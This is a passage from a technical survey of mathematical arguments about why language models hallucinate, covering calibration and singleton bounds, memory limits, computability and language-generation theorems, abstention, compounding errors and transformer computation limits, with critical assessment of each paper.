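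Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple models that choose each word based on the one to six words before it, then asked a person and four language models whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about falsehood, because the judges were looking for text that didn't resemble a review, so a false but sensible review would have passed.

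### Are all unseen statements equally likely to be true?

Both results depend on this assumption, and for many kinds of statement it is plainly wrong. For example, a new sum with a correct answer is more likely to be true than a new sum with a random one. Kalai and Vempala consider only arbitrary facts, which excludes such cases. Das and Srivastava's set of statements can include every string up to a given length, which makes the assumption much less realistic. Both papers allow some statements to be up to $r$ times as likely to be true as the average, but their results weaken as $r$ grows.

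Under the framework's narrow definition of truth, a correct new conclusion also counts as a hallucination if it would never appear in the source.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions no model could ever make a discovery, because practically all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. They instead assume that some unseen statements form a "frontier" of reasonable conjectures, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For the probability that a model gives to the frontier,

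$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every conjecture on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model makes, on average, one discovery for each hallucination. If each has an 80% chance, it makes four.

They tested this by training language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries in both model families they tried. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

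Singletons therefore have different effects in different fields. In synthetic biographies, where no fact gives any clue to another, guessing about new people produces almost nothing but errors. In chemistry, some guesses are right. Kalai and colleagues' general theorem allows for this difference, because a model that can recognize likely truths has a lower $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ and so a lower minimum error rate. Their formula for birthdays does not allow for it, but this matters little because birthdays are close to arbitrary.

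### Limited memory

So far, the problem has been facts that the model never saw. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes this problem by assuming a closed world, where the model has seen every fact and all other claims count as false. The model's only task is to score each plausible claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Its memory is limited, and the facts are random, so it can't work them out from a rule.

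The theorem applies when facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims. If $\mu_K$ is the distribution of the model's scores for facts and $\mu_N$ is the distribution for non-facts, the memory needed for each fact, in bits, is at least

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

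Guo and Li then worked out which scores make the best use of a given amount of memory when cross-entropy measures the error. One might expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts, or to give uncertain claims middling scores. The best strategy is instead to give every fact the same high score, most non-facts a score of 0, and a fraction $q$ of non-facts the same high score as the facts. The memory needed for each fact is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so

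$$q = 2^{-\text{bits per fact}}$$

With one bit per fact, the model confidently accepts half of all false claims. With two bits it accepts a quarter, and with ten about one in a thousand. Informally, this is because a short description that fits every fact will also fit some other claims, and ruling those out makes the description longer.

The accepted non-facts have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that excludes the non-facts also excludes every fact.

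The trade-off is a little more flexible if the model only has to answer yes or no. Recognizing every fact while accepting 1% of false claims takes about 6.6 bits per fact. If the model may also reject half of the facts, this falls to about 2.3 bits. As the number of plausible claims grows without limit, so does the memory needed to accept no false ones, unless the model rejects everything.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained very small networks (8,767 to 33,085 parameters) to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts and reject other strings as non-facts. When the scores for facts were concentrated near one high value, a visible share of the non-facts scored just as high. The networks needed only about 12% more bits than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the training objective put more weight on recognizing facts, the networks also accepted many more non-facts.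 When it put little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out, which the theory does not predict.

In another experiment, Guo and Li froze Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, and trained a small add-on to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. Over twelve runs, the results were 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off. With the larger add-on, the scores reflected about 3.5 bits per number. At that level, even the best possible strategy would give about 9% of false numbers the same confidence as real ones. Storing 10,000 random 13-digit numbers without error takes about 31 bits each.

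These experiments support the theory's account of how networks accept or reject claims. They don't measure how often a chatbot would generate a false claim, because none of the models tested generated answers. The experiments also deliberately gave the models very little memory. Guo and Li's small networks stored about two bits per parameter, and at that rate a model with 100 billion parameters could store 200 billion bits. If it used 1% of that capacity for 100 million random facts, each fact would get 20 bits, and the model would accept only one false claim in a million.

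Guo and Li argue that a model can store far fewer random facts than its number of parameters suggests, because training methods discourage pure memorization and because language and reasoning take up some of the same capacity. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how many random facts a leading model can store, so it is unclear how much of such a model's hallucination this theorem explains.

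### The puzzle of invented references

Chatbots have often invented books, articles and court cases. According to Kalai and Vempala, a court fined some lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. The singleton results do not predict such inventions. People publish work to make it known, so a typical article appears in its author's list of publications, on a university website, in several indexes and in other articles. References should therefore have a low singleton rate and a minimum hallucination rate close to zero.

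On 9 May 2025, for example, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, and dated them to 2002, 2005 and 2007.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. The formula counts only the facts that no method could have learned, so the minimum holds however well a model learns the rest. In practice, a model rarely learns a fact from seeing it twice. The largest model that Kandpal and colleagues tested was usually wrong even on questions with about 10 relevant training documents. A model may therefore fail to recall a reference that appears five times, even though that reference is not a singleton.

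Both papers by Kalai and his co-authors attribute the errors mainly to the model. The earlier one suggests limited capacity, since a network must store much besides titles. The later one calls this a case of a poor model, noting that a simple database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable. The training text contains the information, but the network fails to keep it in a usable form.

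Guo and Li's theorem makes this explanation precise, and their ISBN experiment comes closest to testing it directly. The model saw all 10,000 real ISBNs in each of 80 rounds of training and still could not reliably tell them from false ones. This result may not carry over to titles, which, unlike ISBNs, contain meaningful words that a model can partly predict from the author and subject.

The number of plausible alternatives may matter too. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so a model that accepts one false claim in a million will almost never accept any of them. An article question could have a billion plausible titles, and the same model would accept about a thousand false ones. This would help explain why references are a particular problem even though they appear often, but none of these papers tested it.

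### Base models and assistants

The minimum error rates apply to models that fit their training text well, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training changes the objective, so $\delta$ need not stay small, and a model can get below the minimum error rate by abstaining.

However, a large $\delta$ allows a low error rate but doesn't guarantee one. A model can also become miscalibrated by growing overconfident, as the post-trained models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests did, and such a model may make as many errors as before. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular kind of post-training will reduce hallucination.

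The assumptions also make the minimum lower than it would be in practice. Real training text contains falsehoods that a model can copy. Users may ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, which would raise the share of questions that the model can't answer.

None of the proofs depends on the model writing its answer in a single pass, because they use only the probability of each complete text or the score of each claim. If a model drafted and revised every answer before showing it, and its final answers matched the training text equally well, Kalai and colleagues' minimum would be the same.

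## Proofs of inevitability from computability and language learning

The minimum error rates for calibrated models apply only to models that fit their training text well. Other proofs apply to any computer program, regardless of its training. Some come from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute, and others from the theory of learning a language from examples.

A toy family of "languages" helps to explain these proofs. In this field a language is a set of valid strings, and here the strings are whole numbers. One language contains every whole number from 0 upwards, another every whole number from −1 upwards, another from −2 upwards, and so on. One last language has no lower limit and contains all whole numbers. One of these languages is the true one, and a model hallucinates if it presents a number outside that language as valid. The family simplifies an example from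 Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a program that responds to every question, and the truth as a function $f$ that gives each question its one correct answer. They require $f$ to be computable, meaning that some program could produce the correct answer to every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from $f$ on even one question.

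Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose someone lists some models and asks each of them which negative numbers are valid:

| | Is −1 valid? | Is −2 valid? | Is −3 valid? | Is −4 valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (assumes no floor) | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 (assumes a floor of 0) | No | **No** | No | No |
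| Model 3 (assumes a floor of −2) | Yes | Yes | **No** | No |
| Model 4 (assumes a floor of −3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| The truth, $f$ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The function $f$ gives the opposite of Model 1's answer to the first question, the opposite of Model 2's answer to the second, and so on down the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. The list of models can be infinite, as long as a program can produce it. A program can then find the correct answer to question 100 by running Model 100 on that question and reversing its answer.

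More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give every stage of a model's training its own row. They order the rows so that $f$'s answers to a model's training questions are fixed before they reach that model's row.

In a stronger version of the proof, every model errs on infinitely many questions. For question 100, for example, $f$ gives an answer that differs from those of the first 100 models. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, Model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and so on. This version requires questions with many possible answers, because two models could give both answers to a yes-or-no question and leave none for $f$.

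A single $f$ can make every existing language model hallucinate, because a program could list all models that run as fast as these do. No program can list every computable model, so in the most general version of the theorem the choice of $f$ depends on the model.

The theorem also covers a model that reasons before answering, or that samples several answers and takes a vote, because it is still one program with one row in the table. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations with these methods. They accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that looks things up, because such a model gets information about $f$ from outside its training examples.

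The theorem only shows that each model would be wrong if the truth were a certain $f$, which Xu and colleagues constructed to contradict that model. In the table, $f$ makes −1 invalid and −2 valid, which is not true of any language in the toy family. The theorem is therefore weak support for their further argument that the formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too.

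If the truth has to come from the toy family, a model can learn it from numbers labelled valid or invalid. The model treats every number as valid until it is given an invalid one, and from then on it places the floor just above the highest invalid number so far. After finitely many examples, it makes no more errors. The diagonal argument works only if the truth can be any computable function.

Xu and colleagues also list problems that models will get wrong because solving them takes too much computation, which is a separate limit.

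### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

A model can be wrong on infinitely many possible questions and still almost never give a wrong answer, if those questions are rarely asked. Suppose half of the questions a model is asked are about −1, a quarter about −2, an eighth about −3, and so on. If it is wrong about every number below −10, it errs on infinitely many possible questions, but only about one time in 1,024.

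Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, use this to answer the diagonal argument. They accept the argument and even strengthen it, with a single truth that defeats every computable model at once (though that truth is not itself computable). But they measure hallucination by its probability,

$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr_{S \sim \mu}\big(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\big)$$

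where $S$ is a question drawn from the distribution $\mu$, $h(S)$ is the model's answer and $F_0(S)$ is the set of acceptable answers. They prove that a training method can push this probability as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is. The training examples must all be correct, there must be enough of them, and their questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions.

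The proof uses a simple program that stores every training question with its answer. If a question comes up again, the program repeats the stored answer, and otherwise it returns a blank. As the number of training examples grows, unseen questions become less and less likely.

The number of examples needed is enormous. If the alphabet has $A$ characters and nearly all questions have at most $n$ characters, the proof needs about

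$$\frac{2A^{n+1}}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{A^{n+1}}{\varepsilon}$$

examples to bring the hallucination probability below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\varepsilon$. For 27 characters, questions of up to 20 characters and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, that is about 10<sup>34</sup> examples. Suzuki and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs a number that grows exponentially with question length, because they assume nothing that would let a model use one answer to work out another. Real language has a great deal of structure, so they don't expect practical models to need this much data.

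This is a good reply to the claim that the diagonal argument explains everyday hallucinations, because the limits of computability are not what makes a chatbot invent someone's birthday. But the reply doesn't show that a realistic amount of training would make hallucinations rare.

The program in the proof also never gives a false answer, however little data it has. It fails only by leaving answers blank, which counts as hallucination under this formula but not under the "plausible but false" definition. The only effect of more data is that the program answers more inputs.

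### Generating valid strings without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a different task, in which an algorithm must produce new valid strings after seeing only examples of valid ones. An adversary picks a language from a list that the algorithm knows, and shows it strings from that language one at a time. The adversary chooses the order but must eventually show every string in the language. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string and gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The algorithm "generates in the limit" if, from some point on, every string it outputs is valid and not yet among the examples.

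In 1967 Mark Gold studied the harder task of naming the language and showed that it is often impossible. The toy family is one such case, because no algorithm can identify every language in it. If the lowest number so far is −5, the floor could be −5 or lower, or there could be no floor. An algorithm that always takes the lowest number so far as the floor will always be wrong if there is no floor. An algorithm that guesses "no floor" will never receive evidence against its guess, even if there is a floor.

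Generating valid numbers is easy by comparison, because the algorithm can output a number larger than any it has seen, which is valid in every language in the family.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step $t$, their method works as follows:

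1. Take the first $t$ languages on the list and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Of those left, keep the ones that are contained in every remaining language earlier on the list.
3. Output a new string from the last language kept.

Suppose the list starts with the language without a floor, followed by those with floors of 0, −1, −2 and so on, and the first three examples are 5, −1 and 3. The first step discards the language with a floor of 0. The language with a floor of −1 is contained in the one without a floor, so the algorithm keeps both and outputs a number from the language with a floor of −1, such as 0. This number is valid whether the true language has a floor of −1, a floor of −8 or no floor.

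The method works for other lists because the true language has some position on the list. Any earlier language that doesn't contain the whole true language lacks some valid string, which the adversary must eventually show. Once the adversary has shown such a string for each of these earlier languages, step 2 always keeps the true language, and any later language it keeps is contained in the true one.

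Valid generation therefore does not require knowing exactly what is true. However, the theorem does not limit how many errors the algorithm makes before it stops making them, and the algorithm cannot tell when it has made its last one. In the basic version, the algorithm chooses what to output, whereas a chatbot has to respond to the user's question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts, but only when the prompts meet further conditions.

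### Validity against breadth

The algorithm keeps its output valid by restricting what it generates. In the toy family, it never outputs a number below the lowest it has seen, even if there is no floor. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes an even more restricted model, which outputs only "I am a language model" and never hallucinates.

Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also require breadth, meaning the model must be able to produce every valid string it has not seen. They prove that if the languages on a list cannot be identified from examples, no algorithm in a large class can achieve breadth while producing only valid strings. The class includes every algorithm that writes one token at a time.

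Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, reach a similar conclusion from a weaker requirement. Suppose that the examples stop and the algorithm keeps writing forever. It may make a finite number of errors, but its output, together with everything that has already appeared, must cover the whole language. From some point on, this must hold whenever the examples stop. For some lists no algorithm can do this, and the toy family shows why:

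1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the floor were 0. Since that may be true, the algorithm must at some point reach a state in which, left to itself, it would write only finitely many negative numbers.
2. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards, as if the floor were −1. The algorithm must again reach a state in which it would write only finitely many numbers below the floor.
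3. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on forever.

Every whole number eventually appears, so the true language has no smallest number. But the algorithm repeatedly reached states in which it would have missed infinitely many valid numbers.

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that examples of invalid strings make breadth possible again. In the toy family, a learner can locate the floor from a single invalid number just below it. They take this result as support for human feedback in post-training. The comparison is loose, because their proof relies on an unlimited supply of labelled strings, while human feedback covers very few of the false statements a model could make.

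An algorithm can achieve partial breadth without seeing invalid examples. Researchers measure this breadth by putting the valid strings in a fixed order and calculating what share of the first $n$ the algorithm ever outputs, as $n$ grows. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) describes an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and covers at least one eighth of any language on a countable list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raises this to one half, which is the best possible because the adversary can show the other half as examples before the algorithm outputs them. If the adversary shows only 40% of the language, the algorithm covers at least 20%. These findings are compatible with the impossibility results because they count everything the algorithm outputs over an endless run, while the impossibility results concern what it could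 output from one moment onwards.

Coverage that averages one half can still leave very long gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure that requires coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the best achievable coverage by that measure can be anywhere from zero to one half. An algorithm that achieves the best coverage for one language may have to do worse on another.

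### Permitting a steady rate of errors

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, errors must eventually stop. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow them to continue forever at a limited rate. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to $t$ at which the algorithm's output was wrong, its hallucination rate is at most $\beta$ if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta$$

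This permission makes a difference only for uncountable families, which have too many members to put in a numbered list. The toy family is countable, but it is part of an uncountable family, the one containing every infinite set of whole numbers. If the truth can be any set in that larger family, generation fails. The adversary always shows a number larger than any that it or the algorithm has produced, so every number the algorithm outputs turns out to be invalid.

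Other uncountable families are less extreme. In one, the strings come in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the adversary shows one string from a block, the algorithm can infer that the rest of the block is valid. When the block runs out, either of two blocks could come next, and the adversary picks one that the algorithm did not guess. The algorithm therefore makes one error per block, or 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps (2%) and 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%), so the errors never stop but their rate approaches zero.

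Panigrahi and colleagues then prove that the rates form a strict hierarchy. For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they construct a family for which the lowest achievable hallucination rate is $\beta$. Permitting more errors does not always allow more breadth, because for one family every algorithm covers a vanishing share of the truth, whatever its hallucination rate.

The forced errors in the block example resemble guesses at the birthday of someone who is not in the training text, since the data given to the algorithm doesn't favour any one option. But the algorithm can detect when a block has run out. If it could output nothing at those steps, it would never make an error, and its coverage would approach 100%. The definition doesn't allow this because it requires an output at every step.

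### A program that says "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. Their program never states a falsehood because it answers only from a database of correct answers and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know."

A program that always answers "I don't know" is computable, so it has a row in Xu and colleagues' table. Under their formal definition it hallucinates, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer. In their discussion, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that any model that answers even one question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world.

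This kind of inevitability means little in practice. A calculator can add 3 and 8 without having seen that sum before, so it is wrong in a formal world where the answer is not 11, even though it is right under ordinary addition.

Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for models that must answer, or that must match the distribution of their training text, as in the calibration-based bounds. Other models can avoid errors by abstaining, but a program with a small database would abstain on most questions.

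### How much a system that never errs can answer

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions such a system could be guaranteed to answer. The system responds to every question with "Yes", "No" or an abstention, and only a wrong "Yes" or "No" counts as a hallucination. The limit on how many it can answer comes from pairs of sets that are computably inseparable, which means no program that always responds can say "Yes" to every member of one set and "No" to every member of the other.

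In a standard example, set A contains the programs that print "No" when given their own text as input, and set B contains those that print "Yes". No system can print "Yes" for every program in A and "No" for every program in B. If one could, a version modified to print "No" instead of abstaining would give the same answers for A and B. If this version prints "Yes" when given its own text, it belongs to B and should have printed "No". If it prints "No", it belongs to A and should have printed "Yes".

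So a system that never errs must abstain on some members of A or B, even though all of those questions have definite answers. Imamura presents this as a new application of known mathematics, and gives the example of statements that a standard theory of arithmetic can prove or refute. A program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time would eventually settle every such statement. But if a statement has neither, the search never ends, and any general rule for stopping it would also stop the search on some statements that can be settled.

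The system must abstain on infinitely many answerable questions, since a database could supply any finite number of missing answers. The theorem doesn't determine how often people ask these questions, so they could be as rare as the errors in Suzuki and colleagues' reply.

It also doesn't apply to simpler subjects. An algorithm can decide whether any statement is true in arithmetic that has only addition, and in the toy family it only has to compare a number with the floor. Birthdays and book titles form a finite list, so computability doesn't limit how many questions about them a system can answer without error.

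| Result | Main assumptions | What it proves | Does abstention escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The truth can be any computable function, and the model learns only from examples | For each model there is a truth on which it errs infinitely often | Yes, if "I don't know" does not count as an error |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Enough correct training examples, from the same distribution as users' questions | The probability of error can be as small as one likes | Nothing to escape; the program in the proof fails only by returning blanks |
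| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | A countable list of infinite languages, with every valid string eventually shown | An algorithm can stop making errors and still produce new valid strings | Nothing to escape |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The languages cannot be identified from valid examples; the algorithm belongs to a broad class | No such algorithm is both valid and fully broad | It avoids errors but does not provide breadth |
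| Charikar and Pabbaraju | Only valid examples; finitely many errors allowed | For some lists, no algorithm can cover the whole language | It avoids errors but does not provide coverage |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | An uncountable family and an output at every step | For every rate above zero, some family allows that hallucination rate but no lower | Yes, but the definition does not allow it |
| Imamura | A computable system that always responds, and questions from a computably inseparable pair | A system that never errs cannot answer all of these questions | No, the theorem already allows abstention and limits coverage |

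## Arguments that a single pass is limited in itself

Most of the proofs so far also apply to a model that drafts and revises its answers. Three other arguments concern the limits of writing an answer in a single pass: the model cannot change a token after writing it, it does a fixed amount of computation before each token, and it cannot supply a fact it never learned.

### Commitment to earlier tokens

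Once the sampler has picked "Poly" as the start of an expansion of PGGB, every later token builds on it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, turned this problem into a formula. The slides for a Harvard lecture by LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, assume that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

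$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%, about 37% of 100-token answers and 0.7% of 500-token answers are free of error. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he gave the same argument as the reason models hallucinate, but called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His 2025 slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, still include the formula, now with that assumption written beside it.

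The 1% is only an illustration. If 90% of a model's 500-token answers were free of error, the formula would put $e$ at about 0.02%. But a smaller $e$ only slows the decline. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the share of correct answers halves about every 70 tokens if $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%.

The formula also predicts that short answers are nearly always right. At an error rate of 1% per token, a five-token answer should be correct 95% of the time, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. Compounding cannot be the main cause of errors like these.

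For long answers, the main reply is that errors are neither independent nor irreversible. Strictly, the argument can do without independence. If $e_t$ is the probability that token $t$ ruins an answer that was still correct up to that point, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

whether or not errors are independent. The exponential decline comes from assuming that $e_t$ stays the same throughout the answer.

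Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does not. They divide an answer into $k$ key tokens, which carry factual claims or logical steps, and the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. In a false expansion of PGGB, "Poly" is a key token and "nomial" is not. Their model is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

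They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, which would mean 45 key tokens in a 500-token answer. If each key token has a 1% chance of error and the others have none, 64% of such answers would be correct, compared with 0.7% under LeCun's formula.

This gain comes from assuming fewer errors, not from concentrating them on a few tokens. With the same number of errors as before, each key token would have an 11% chance of being wrong, and only 0.5% of answers would be correct. Arbuzov and colleagues also assume that $k$ grows more slowly than the answer, or stops growing. That may hold for a long explanation of one idea, but a long biography adds new facts in almost every sentence. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the share of correct answers still falls exponentially, to 1.1% at 5,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody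 has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 tokens each, and 1% of the tokens are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 37 answers contain none. If they come in runs of ten within the same answer, at least 90 answers contain none. According to the commitment argument, one wrong token leads to others, so errors should cluster. This conflicts with the assumption of independence that the argument's formula usually relies on.

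Miranda proposes testing a model in which errors are reversible. If an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability $r$, the probability of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this is 91% regardless of the answer's length. Miranda has not yet reported results. The systems Miranda has in mind do not answer in a single pass, because a separate program, such as a proof checker, rejects a bad step so that the model can try again.

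Within a single pass, a model can recover from an error only by writing a correction. "The tower opened in 1899, or rather 1889" ends with the right date, but the reader has already seen the wrong one. Whether this counts as a correct answer depends on how correctness is defined. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which analyses how quality falls over a long output, excludes such recoveries by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

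*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (Borrill, 2026) makes a broader claim that does not depend on the formula. It describes hallucination as a "structural consequence" of writing forward without checking, and compares it to cloud storage that silently overwrites one version of a file with another. The paper supports this claim with analogies of this kind and reports no experiments on language models.

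Kalai and colleagues reply that people also produce words one at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be converted into next-token probabilities, so generating one token at a time does not in itself force a model to make errors. For example, suppose a model should answer a question about an unknown birthday only with "I don't know". The correct probabilities for the first token are then 100% for "I" and 0% for "Adam", so a model with these probabilities never starts the sentence "Adam Kalai was born on", which it could finish only by guessing.

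This reply deliberately leaves out limits on computation. To find the right probability for the first token, a model may have to work out how each possible answer would end, and its ability to do that is limited.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. In the interview, LeCun pointed out that the amount of computation such a model does depends on the size of the network and the number of tokens, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, measured this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Any prompt of 17 tokens took about 109 billion arithmetic operations, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

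One paper puts the limit on a single pass at about $N^2 d$ operations, for a prompt of $N$ tokens and internal states of $d$ numbers. It concludes that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the task requires more. The proof uses a standard theorem that some problems need more time than any given limit allows.

The general point is sound for an answer that the model must give immediately, but several of the details are not:

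- **The limit applies to one run of the network.** The network runs again for every token, so a longer response involves more work.
- **Some of the examples do not exceed it.** Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. But the prompt has to contain all $2n^2$ entries, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is already larger.
- **A task may have a shortcut.** Sikka and Sikka argue that a model cannot count the strings of length $k$ that one can form from $n$ tokens, because listing them takes too long. The count is simply $n^k$.

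They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by luck, and they don't consider a model that declines to answer.

For many tasks, the relevant count is the number of steps that must happen one after another, not the total number of operations. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one relation to the result of another. In its example, the prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. To give the birthday of Frédéric's father, the model must first find the father and then look up his birthday. A wrong answer is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the prompt.

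Their proof involves three imaginary people. Grace knows everyone's father, Faye knows everyone's birthday, and Xavier has to give the birthday of a particular person's father. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can name the father, but Faye doesn't know whose birthday Xavier needs, so she has to send the entire list. If there are $n$ people and $n$ possible answers, that takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits.

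A single attention layer faces the same difficulty, because it gathers information from every part of the prompt at once. If it has $H$ attention heads (units that gather information separately), and each head outputs $d$ numbers with a precision of $p$ bits, it can pass on only $H(d+1)p$ bits from Faye's part of the prompt. When this is less than $n \log_2 n$, the layer's error rate on random lists is at least

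$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

For instance, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on about 66,000 bits. A list of 10,000 people needs about 133,000 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

Real models have dozens of layers, and a second layer can look up the birthday after the first has found the father. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this case. Another of their results applies to any fixed number of layers and covers tasks such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps connects two items. That result depends on an unproven conjecture about computer memory and applies only to inputs above some unknown size.

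Writing intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because each new token lets the model use the result of the previous step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much this helps for a prompt of $n$ tokens:

| Intermediate tokens before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute |
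| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states through the prompt |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer, and the claim that a direct answer cannot do as much depends on standard conjectures. Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit they describe. Even with these caveats, the table conflicts with their first reason, that the work per token stays the same. Their second reason, that models cannot write enough reasoning, holds for some tasks. For example, a model would have to check roughly 10<sup>17</sup> routes to prove that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative.

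In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with reasoned ones. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. One of their tasks amounts to applying a list of rearrangements to five objects and giving the final result, out of 60 possible results. For long lists, the ceiling is no higher than guessing.

Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved lists of every tested length, from 8 to 128. When He and colleagues erased those steps before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer directly did well only on short lists, although adding layers let them handle longer ones. The theory also implies that a vote among ten direct answers would not help on long enough lists, because running a network a fixed number of times still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth.

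Erasing the reasoning of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. This shows how much these models depend on their reasoning, but it doesn't show that a direct answer must fail. Nobody knows the highest accuracy that direct answers could reach on these problems, and a model trained to answer them directly might do better.

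The popular example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a poor illustration of the same problem, because a direct answer only requires adding up the Ds in each of the four tokens D/EEP/SEE/K (1, 0, 0 and 0), which circuits of fixed depth can do easily. DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling out the name, while other models have given answers as high as 7. This failure is therefore a weakness of the particular model, as Kalai and colleagues also classify it, and better training could remove it.

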